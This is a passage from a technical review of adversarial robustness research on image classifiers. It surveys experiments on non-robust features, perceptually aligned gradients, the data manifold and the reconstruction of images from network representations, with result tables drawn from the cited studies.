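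Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of small medical images, but used only random labels rather than the safer version. Their new networks scored 59.2 per cent on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11, and 81.6 per cent on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage, which they did not measure.

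### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples for which the relabelling experiment fails. He attacked one ResNet-18 using ten others trained on the same data from different starting weights. Each step of the attack moved the image towards the wrong class for the target network and towards the correct class for the other ten. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD.

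He then relabelled the images by the deterministic rule and trained a new network on them. Its predictions on normal test images can match the true labels, which it could only have learned from the perturbations, or the shifted labels, which it would learn from the visible content. The first two rows of the table come from Ilyas and colleagues and the others from Nakkiran. All figures are percentages.

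| How the attacker made the perturbations | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a standard network, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| PGD on a robust network, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| PGD on a standard network, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| PGD on a standard network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

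From the non-transferring perturbations the new network learned nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs.

He also showed that bugs can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate black from white even when an attacker may change every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, find that packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions is also sufficient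 to make a network fragile.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs would not remove adversarial examples, because standard attacks also exploit features that generalise. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for part of their account. If perturbations fool other networks because the networks use the same features, then perturbations that fool no other network should contain nothing to learn, as he found. In the original study, too, the same attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the deterministic images.

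*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs by measuring how a perturbation affects four extra copies of the attacked network, trained from other random seeds. If the perturbation changes the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class would, it has altered features that all of them use. If their outputs hardly change, the perturbation exploits a bug. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks at very small budgets exploited bugs, while at larger budgets most used non-robust features. Bugs are also less likely to survive changes to the image. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time, and non-transferring ones 4 per cent.

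### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, and used it to label the training set. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768 images with their wrong labels. None of these images was perturbed, but the new network reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the normal test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91 per cent of real digits.

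Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a case of knowledge distillation, because the first network's labels carry information about that network, which the second network partly recovers. Ilyas and his co-authors largely agreed, but argued that this information consists of features, which was their point. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a second network that learns this association from the labels will classify some real frogs correctly.

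Their example also shows how the two experiments differ. Green is a visible feature, and Wallace's network chose each wrong label because of something visible in the picture. In the deterministic dataset, a fixed rule chose the label, and only the perturbation connects the picture to real images of that class. Wallace's result therefore does not explain the 43.7 per cent, but it does show that accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of non-robust features. Distillation is not a sufficient explanation either, because the labels on Nakkiran's images also match the first network's predictions, yet a student trained on them learns almost nothing useful.

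### Learning without labels

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features, which are useful to networks that learn from labels, are also useful to networks that learn without them. They trained networks on the robust and standard versions of the rebuilt images from the first construction, using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images.

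On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network kept at least 0.79 of the original accuracy under every learning method. Images rebuilt from a standard network scored as low as 0.31, and 0.43 with contrastive learning. In the original study, which used labels, the two kinds of image scored about the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

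The measurements are informative, but the conclusion depends on what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, which does not depend on how a network learns. In the images rebuilt from a standard network, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and only a faint pattern correlates with it. A method that trains without labels is unlikely to preserve that pattern, so its representations would give a classifier little information about the label. That would explain the low score even if the pattern predicts labels very well.

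Another experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning. Using these features, a new contrastive network reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, while a network trained on labels reached 18.7 per cent. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Each method seems to find its own non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2019, writing that some useful non-robust features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

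### How far standard networks rely on these features

The deterministic experiment on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features that predict labels and are easy for supervised networks to learn. It is much less clear that standard networks mainly rely on them. A new network trained on images rebuilt from a robust network labelled 85.4 per cent of test photographs correctly, and one trained on images rebuilt from a standard network labelled 87.7 per cent correctly. Most photographs evidently contain enough of either kind of information to predict the label, so these results don't show which kind a network uses when it has both.

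Ilyas and his co-authors present the deterministic dataset as a way to measure which kind of feature a network relies on more, since both kinds predict the training labels. The new network followed the true labels 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted ones 16.2 per cent, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see. But Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD gave nearly equal figures under one budget and the opposite result under the other, so the balance depends on the attack. The dataset may also exaggerate how much networks rely on non-robust features, because PGD strengthens those features in each image until they outweigh everything else, whereas ordinary photographs have not been altered in this way.

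It would be more direct to remove the non-robust features and measure how much accuracy drops. Mouton and colleagues came close to this by comparing standard and adversarially trained networks on their medical images. The adversarially trained networks were between 2 and 12 percentage points less accurate. On the tissue slides, for instance, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. If the whole drop is due to the missing features, it shows how much they add to the robust ones, but not how much the standard network was using them, since a network that loses one cue can learn to use another.

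All of these experiments involve either altered images or a second network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) instead studies standard networks on unmodified photographs, and reports that non-robust features sometimes push the networks towards the wrong answer. In those cases, at least, the networks are relying on those features.

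## The input gradients of robust models

Rebuilding a dataset shows what a new network can learn from certain features. The input gradient shows more directly what an existing network responds to, and it needs no retraining. This gradient, which attackers also use, is the derivative of the loss, or of the score for a class, with respect to each pixel value. A picture of the gradient is strongest at the pixels where a small change would alter the output most.

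### Following the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. Their only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the rest. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

They then used the gradient to change test photographs, running PGD with a much larger budget than in training so that the changes would be visible. With a standard network, the result looked like the original photograph covered in noise, but with a robust network it often looked like a picture of another class. Blending that picture with the original in varying proportions gave a smooth and plausible sequence from one class to the other.

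Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named the phenomenon in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them towards a target class adds what people recognise as features of that class. To turn a dog into a cat, for example, one runs PGD on the dog picture with a large budget, moving the pixels at each step in the direction that raises the "cat" score. Some researchers also use the term for a single gradient picture that highlights the relevant parts of an image.

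Kaur and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 40 on ImageNet pictures, forty times the budget Tsipras and colleagues used for ℓ2 training on the reduced ImageNet. A change of 40 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels moves each color value by about 26 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The procedure fails on a standard network because PGD can raise the "cat" score with a change too faint to see, without producing anything that looks like a cat. Perturbations within the training budget rarely change a robust network's prediction, and larger ones have to alter features that survive small perturbations in order to change it. This does not explain why those features look like whiskers and ears to a person.

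### Making pictures with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the procedure as a general tool. To generate a picture of a class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images of that class, drew a blurry starting image from it, and followed the gradient. According to *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022), Santurkar and colleagues used one robust classifier to generate images, fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution pictures, turn sketches into photographs and convert one kind of object into another. They did not mean to compete with systems built for these tasks. It is surprising that a classifier contains enough information to draw the classes, since it only has to learn to tell them apart.

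All of those networks were adversarially trained with PGD, so the effect could have come from either robustness or PGD itself. Kaur and colleagues therefore tested randomized smoothing. They smoothed an ImageNet classifier with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the image. Changing images along these gradients also produced recognisable objects, so alignment doesn't depend on PGD training. The pictures often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of the object across the picture.

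Some of this effect may come from the averaging. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that gradients averaged over noisy copies tend to look sharper than a standard network's ordinary gradients. A smoothed network differs from a standard one in both its training and this averaging, and the pictures alone don't show how much each contributes.

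Sandoval-Segura extended the test to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a photograph. He blanked out a 100-by-100-pixel square and followed the gradient to find pixels that would make the network reproduce the correct labels. This produced fine, meaningless patterns when he used a standard network. With an adversarially trained one, it filled in an aeroplane's rudder and made its cabin continuous. The same network yielded a good right headlight on a car, but the left one failed, and the method could not produce a face.

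He also tried a network in which only the early, feature-computing part was adversarially trained. Under attack, it labelled 68.4 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 20.5 per cent for the standard network and 80.4 per cent for the fully adversarially trained one, but it could not fill in the missing squares convincingly. A fair amount of robustness is apparently not enough for alignment. The evidence is weak, though, because a network can get many pixels right by labelling most of a picture as background, and because limited computing power forced him to stop adversarial training early.

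Researchers still use robust classifiers to help generate images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model, which gradually turns noise into images. It runs the model backwards from real photographs to get half-finished images that are known to lead to good results. It then trains a classifier to tell these from the half-finished images the model normally produces, and uses the classifier's gradient to correct the model's images. The classifier is trained adversarially, which keeps its gradient stable and meaningful.

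### How much robustness alignment needs

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues found aligned gradients in networks with little robustness (*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, 2020). They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table gives each network's test accuracy, in percent, without an attack and under PGD attacks of two sizes.

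| Training budget | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 90.9 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Even when networks were adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, their input gradients followed the objects in the images. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with a budget of 32/255, images of cats came to look like dogs and images of trucks like cars, while the standard network's images only became noisy.

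Sandoval-Segura concludes that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true of robustness at 8/255, where the network trained at 1/255 got only 4.5 per cent right. But at 4/255 that network got 34.3 per cent right and the standard network almost none, so the network trained at 1/255 has some robustness. The experiment shows that alignment appears at small training budgets, but not that it can appear without robustness.

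The result is also useful for studying underspecification. Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones, but here the standard network and the one trained at 1/255 are equally accurate on clean images. Their gradients still look quite different, so accuracy evidently does not determine what the gradients look like. However, their accuracy, about 91 per cent, is low for a wide network on CIFAR-10. For standard networks as accurate as Mądry and colleagues', adversarial training might reduce accuracy even at small perturbation budgets.

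Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require anyone to judge a picture. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on bird photographs, using only the species labels, and then used each network to draw a box around the bird. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area covered by the two boxes. The standard network placed 60.4 per cent of its boxes correctly, while networks with training budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 placed 77.9, 74.6 and 69.9 per cent correctly. The smallest budget, which gave the best result, lowered species accuracy only from 81.1 to 78.7 per cent.

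### Training for alignment directly

If robust training aligns the gradients, does aligning the gradients make a network robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks for alignment without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss is

CE(f(x), y) + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

CE is the usual classification loss, and fₜ(x) is the score for class t. The target direction g(x, t) is meant to show how image x should change to look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, whatever their lengths, so the loss does not directly reward small gradients, which other researchers had already linked to robustness.

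Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. In three of them the direction runs from the image to a representative of the target class, g(x, t) = rₜ − x, where rₜ is an arbitrary training image, the average image of the class, or the nearest image from the class. The fourth comes from diffusion models, which are generative networks that learn to remove noise from images. From such a model one can estimate the score, the gradient of the log-probability of an image with respect to its pixels. Bayes' rule then gives the direction for a class:

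∇ₓ log p(t|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|t) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

They checked by eye that the trained networks had aligned gradients, then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. Their ResNet-18 networks labelled these percentages of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
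| Aligned to class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned to nearest images | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Aligned to diffusion-model directions | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Every kind of alignment gave substantial ℓ2 robustness, but lowered clean accuracy more than ℓ2 adversarial training did. Against an ℓ2 attack of twice the size, accuracy was 30.4 per cent for the network aligned to diffusion-model directions and 18.8 per cent for the ℓ2 adversarially trained network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 66.0 per cent with the diffusion-model directions and 46.0 per cent with adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients look better and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to ℓ2 adversarial training raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 19.6 to 23.5 per cent.

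These are large effects, but it isn't clear that they come from the gradients' resemblance to anything people see. The vector rₜ − x is the gradient of −½‖x − rₜ‖², so a network that matched such targets in length as well as direction would score each class by the image's distance from a representative. It would be fairly hard to fool whether or not its gradients looked meaningful, because a small perturbation hardly changes that distance. Showing that the meaning matters would require comparing these targets with others that are equally smooth but meaningless to people. The diffusion-model directions also bring in knowledge from a second network, much as a student network learns by matching a teacher's gradients.

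### Robustness off the data manifold

Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of pixel values. The two-Gaussian model leaves this fact out, but Srinivas and colleagues base their explanation on it.

They assume that realistic images lie on a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At any image, the tangent space contains the directions in which one can move a short way and stay on the surface. Turning a dog's head slightly is roughly such a move, while adding a faint checkerboard is not. One can split any small change u into a part along the tangent space and a part u_off at right angles to it, and split the gradient g of a class score f in the same way. A model is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

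E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

where u is random normal noise. Its gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ if

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ

For very small noise the two conditions are equivalent, as follows.

1. A small change u alters the score by approximately g · u.
2. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖².
3. The off-manifold part of the noise is at right angles to the tangent space, so it acts only on g_off, and the average squared change is σ²‖g_off‖².
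4. Dividing the second average by the first leaves ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

Suppose a gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and a component of length 1 perpendicular to it. Its squared length is 10, and the perpendicular component contributes 1 of that, so ρ is 0.1 under both definitions.

The proof is short because the two definitions measure nearly the same thing. It is harder to explain why robust training should produce this property, since it penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues give an argument based on gradient-norm regularisation, which adds λ‖g‖² to the loss. This penalty equals λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖², where g_on is the part of the gradient along the manifold and g_off is the part at right angles to it. The training images all lie on the manifold, so the network needs g_on to tell them apart. Shrinking g_on therefore eventually lowers accuracy,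 while shrinking g_off does not. The argument is exact for a linear model with weight decay, because the weights are a weighted sum of the training images. If those images all lie in a flat subspace, changing an input at right angles to it has no effect on the output. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background, which is also part of realistic images. To deal with this they consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of each class. Its gradient for class i is

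∇ₓ log p(i|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ₓ log p(x|j)

If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the background contributes the same vector d to every term, and d − Σⱼ p(j|x)·d = 0 because the probabilities add up to 1. Only the parts of the image that carry information about the label remain in the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues call the corresponding surface the signal manifold, and propose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on it. If every part of an image carries information about the label, even the ideal classifier's gradient highlights the whole image.

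### Testing the explanation

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths, using ten random seeds. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. Then they perturbed images by the same amount along the tangent space and at right angles to it, and measured how much the outputs changed.

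Standard networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training grew stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, until the networks were more sensitive to on-manifold changes. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply, as expected from the argument about the two parts of the penalty.

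To measure alignment, they compared each network's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked and then declined. They distinguish three regimes:

- **Weak robustness**: the network is accurate but still sensitive off the manifold, and its gradients look noisy.
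- **Bayes-aligned robustness**: the network is accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold, and its gradients are the most similar to the score.
- **Excessive robustness**: the network has become insensitive to realistic changes as well, and both accuracy and alignment suffer.

This account implies that a network can be too robust for its gradients to be informative. Aggarwal and colleagues' bird results are consistent with this, since they were best at the smallest budget.

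The sensitivity test supports the theorem less than it appears to. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 128 dimensions lie along the manifold and 2,944 lie off it. If random on-manifold and off-manifold changes of equal size affect the output equally, ‖g_off‖² must be 23 times ‖g_on‖², and ρ is about 0.96. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give about the same ρ. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie along the manifold, on-manifold changes would have to move the output nearly five times as far as off-manifold ones. So when a robust network becomes more sensitive to on-manifold changes than to off-manifold ones, its gradient has only begun to align with the manifold.

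Srinivas and colleagues also tested the signal manifold directly in a smaller experiment. They placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, where it had no relation to the label, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network, whose gradients also looked meaningful. The experimenters knew which pixels mattered, so they did not have to infer this from the picture.

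### Objections to reading the gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021), objected that the gradients of a standard classifier's class scores can change without changing its loss. Adding the same function h(x) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax that converts scores to probabilities then has a factor of exp(h(x)) in both its numerator and denominator, which cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by ∇h(x), and h can be any differentiable function. In principle, two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every image could therefore have completely different score gradients, one noisy and the other full of recognisable shapes.

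The objection doesn't apply to gradients of the loss or of the difference between two scores, because ∇h(x) cancels there too. Tsipras and colleagues displayed and followed loss gradients, so their observation stands. The objection is a bigger problem for the later studies. Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of a class score, and Ganz and colleagues trained such gradients. In their main CIFAR-10 test, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten class scores. That sum depends only on the average score, which doesn't affect the probabilities. They found the same pattern using only the predicted class's score, but that gradient also includes the part that the probabilities leave undetermined. Repeating the measurement on differences between scores would remove the doubt.

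Another difficulty is that researchers often judge alignment by looking at a few pictures. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge doing this, and note that an image can change in countless equally good ways to look more like a given class. Comparing gradients with a diffusion model's score gives a number, but it treats one direction as correct, and the score is only a proxy for the ideal classifier's gradient. The score for a class also includes the background, which the ideal gradient leaves out. The proportion of correctly placed boxes and the sensitivity to a known irrelevant letter are cruder measures but easier to interpret.

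The most serious objection is that a gradient people can read need not explain the network's decision. Srinivas and colleagues note that the demand for clear pictures has led to explanation methods whose striking results do not depend on the model. An input gradient does depend on the model, because it is the network's own derivative, and changing the input along it changes the network's answer. But it describes only the effect of small changes. If a dog's ears and muzzle are each enough for a confident answer, a small change to either hardly affects the answer, and the gradient may be close to zero at both. A robust network's gradient is also evidence only about that network, and not about a standard network, whose gradient still looks like noise.

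### Counterfactual images for standard classifiers

One way around this last difficulty is to use a robust network to explain a standard one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with counterfactual images. A counterfactual image is a picture changed as little as possible so that a classifier gives it a different label. Ideally, it shows a person what would have had to be different for the picture to get that label. But an adversarial example also fits this definition if "as little as possible" refers to pixel values. Using a generative network to restrict the search to realistic images is not enough, because a flexible generator can also produce realistic images with imperceptible changes that fool the classifier.

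Zaher and colleagues therefore change how they measure distance. They feed two nearby images to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and compare its activations at several layers, dividing by the size of each layer so that large ones do not dominate. In symbols, if J_k is the matrix of derivatives of layer k's activations with respect to the pixels and N_k is the number of activations, the metric is

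G(x) = Σₖ (1/N_k) · J_kᵀ J_k

A faint pattern that the robust network ignores counts as almost no change, while a visible change to an ear counts as a large one. The method has two phases and looks for a geodesic, which is the shortest path between two points under a given metric.

1. Take the original image, say of a cat, and a real image of the target class, say a dog. Let the generator draw a series of images between them, and adjust the series until the sum of squared distances between neighbours is as small as possible.
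2. Release the dog end of the path. Adjust the whole path again, now also requiring the classifier to label the end image "dog". From time to time, cut the path at the image closest to the original that already has this label.

The second phase pulls the end of the path back towards the original cat, so that the final image differs from it only as much as necessary.

To show the effect of the metric, Zaher and colleagues drew four kinds of path between the same pairs of images. Straight lines in the generator's input space and paths based on pixel distance produced distorted or blended animals. Paths based on a standard ResNet-50 were better but still had fading and sudden jumps between classes. Paths based on the robust network had smooth transitions. This is a fair comparison of robust and standard representations, although it again relies on judgement by eye.

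They then compared their counterfactual images with those from four earlier methods, for standard VGG-19 classifiers of animals, faces and plant leaves. On the animal pictures, every method changed the classifier's label at least 92 per cent of the time. Measured with a robust network that was not used in the optimisation, the new images were an average distance of 0.31 from the originals, against 1.75 for the best earlier method. That comparison favours a method that minimises robust distances. Measured with a standard VGG-16, the distances were 0.53 and 0.65, a much smaller advantage, and one earlier method did better in ℓ2 pixel distance. The advantage was larger on LPIPS, at 0.24 against 0.59. The new method also starts from a real image of the target class, which probably helps it produce convincing images.

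The robust metric limits what these images can reveal about a standard classifier. If the classifier labels a cat "cat" partly because of a faint pattern in the fur, changing only that pattern might flip the label, but the method is designed to avoid such changes. The image it returns shows a visible change that is enough to flip the label, without showing how much the classifier relied on visible features to label the original image.

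## Images recovered from representations, and what people see in them

An input gradient shows how a network responds to small changes in an image. Representation inversion tests how much of the whole image the network keeps. Researchers take the image's representation and search for another image with the same representation. If the image they find looks like the original, then images that are similar to the network are also similar to a person, at least in that case.

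### Searching for a matching image

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted robust and standard ResNet-50 networks. If R(x) is the representation of the original image x, the search changes the pixels of a second image x′ to make the relative distance

‖R(x′) − R(x)‖₂ / ‖R(x)‖₂

as small as possible. Suppose R(x) is (3, 4), which has length 5, and R(x′) is (3, 3). The two vectors are 1 apart, so the relative distance is 0.2. Dividing by the length of R(x) makes the figures comparable across networks and doesn't affect which x′ is best.

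In the main experiments, the networks classified images from a reduced ImageNet into nine classes. The robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, labelled 92.4 per cent of clean images correctly and 81.9 per cent under an attack of that size. The standard network labelled 98.0 per cent of clean images correctly and 4.7 per cent under an attack of the same size.

Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of search to rebuild their training images. To invert a picture of a dog starting from a picture of a fish, the search keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the distance between the two pictures' representations with respect to the fish picture's pixels. It then moves the pixels a step of size 1 against the gradient, and repeats this process 10,000 times.

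Engstrom and colleagues let the image move an ℓ2 distance of up to 1,000 from its starting point. This limit had no practical effect, since an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are only 388 apart.

With the standard network, the final picture still looks like the fish, although its representation nearly matches the dog's. The picture looks like the dog when the search uses the robust network, and it has the dog's main features, though it isn't an exact copy. The search with this network reached similar pictures from different starting photographs and from random noise.

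No search is guaranteed to find an exact copy of the original image. A ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 activations, so any image can be changed slightly in at least 148,480 independent directions while leaving its representation unchanged. A vast number of images therefore match each representation, whether the network is robust or standard. The search returns only the one it happens to reach, and others might look quite different.

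Engstrom and colleagues also tried limiting how far the search could move from the starting image. A short move brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was much larger than the training budget of 3. Even under a tight limit, when the match was still poor, some of the target's features were visible. As with input gradients, robustness explains why the change has to be large, but it doesn't explain why the change looks like a dog.

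Engstrom and colleagues also used the robust network's representations to recover random kaleidoscope patterns and pictures from ImageNet classes missing from its training data. The network was trained to classify nine kinds of animal, which doesn't require it to keep the information needed to recover such images. They could also average the representations of two photographs and invert the average to get a plausible intermediate picture, whereas averaging the pixels gives something like a double exposure.

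### Visualising and adding single features

The same search can show what a single activation responds to. One changes the pixels to make one entry of R(x) as large as possible, instead of matching the whole representation. For the robust network, Engstrom and colleagues found that a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from different starting images. The test photographs that most strongly activated it also contained the pattern, which suggests that the pattern was not an artefact of the search. For the standard network, the search usually produced a meaningless image that resembled the starting image.

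Researchers had long made clearer pictures from standard networks by adding a preference for smooth or natural-looking images to the search. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the preference. The preference also did not help much at this layer, where even the improved pictures showed no consistent concept. The robust network did not need it, although the perturbation budget used in training is also a preference that people chose.

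Researchers edited photographs by changing them to increase one activation in a robust model until it exceeded all the others. This added stripes or red limbs to an animal while leaving the rest of the photograph mostly intact.

### Reconstruction with a trained decoder

Robust networks are easier to invert, possibly because their representations contain more information about the image. Alternatively, the information may be the same, but their gradients may lead the search to a recognisable picture. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, separated these explanations by training a decoder, a second network that turns activations into a picture in a single pass, without using the classifier's input gradients.

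The decoder was a generative adversarial network that worked from the 1,000 class scores of robust and standard ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet. One part, the generator, draws a 64-by-64-pixel picture from the scores and random noise, and the other learns to detect pictures that look artificial or don't fit the scores. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and chose the one from the robust network as closer to the original 76.5 per cent of the time. LPIPS, the measure of visual difference, was also lower for the robust network (0.314) than for the standard one (0.376). Robust representations therefore contain more information that a decoder can recover, so better gradients can't be the whole explanation.

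A decoder also adds details it learned from its training images. One trained on ImageNet can produce a convincing spaniel from scores that convey little more than the breed, so a realistic picture is weak evidence about the classifier. Pictures from a third network, a standard Inception-V3, often looked more photographic than those from the standard ResNet but were less faithful to the original, so it matters that Teterwak and colleagues asked people about closeness to the original. They also held the scores fixed and changed only the decoder's noise input to show which details the decoder supplies. These were mostly position, size, pose and left-right orientation, and they varied more for the standard network.

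Feeding the reconstructions back to the classifier made the robust network's advantage look smaller. The robust network gave the reconstruction the same label for 54 per cent of the photographs it had originally labelled correctly, compared with 49.3 per cent for the standard network. Evidently, a reconstruction can look faithful to people and still lack something the classifier needs.

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, deliberately kept the decoder simple. Its layers mirrored the classifier's, and they used the same design for robust and standard networks. They measured reconstruction quality partly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared pixel error falls to a tenth. Robust training raised PSNR from 15.1 to 17.2 decibels for AlexNet, a small early image classifier, cutting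 the error by roughly 40 per cent. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it raised PSNR from 17.4 to 22.1 decibels, cutting the error by about two thirds.

They also ran Engstrom and colleagues' pixel search on the robust AlexNet and got 16.7 decibels. A plain search on a robust network therefore had lower pixel error than a trained decoder on a standard one. The search did worse than the decoder on LPIPS and on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark. A decoder's knowledge of images presumably helps most on these two measures.

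In another experiment, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with several ℓ2 budgets. Higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS indicate better image recovery.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.7 | 13.1 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.9 | 14.4 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
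| 4 | 36.3 | 15.6 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

Any robust training helped, but both measures of visual similarity were best at a budget of 2. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern for input gradients, whose alignment rose and then declined as robust training got stronger.

### Why a classifier keeps what it does not need

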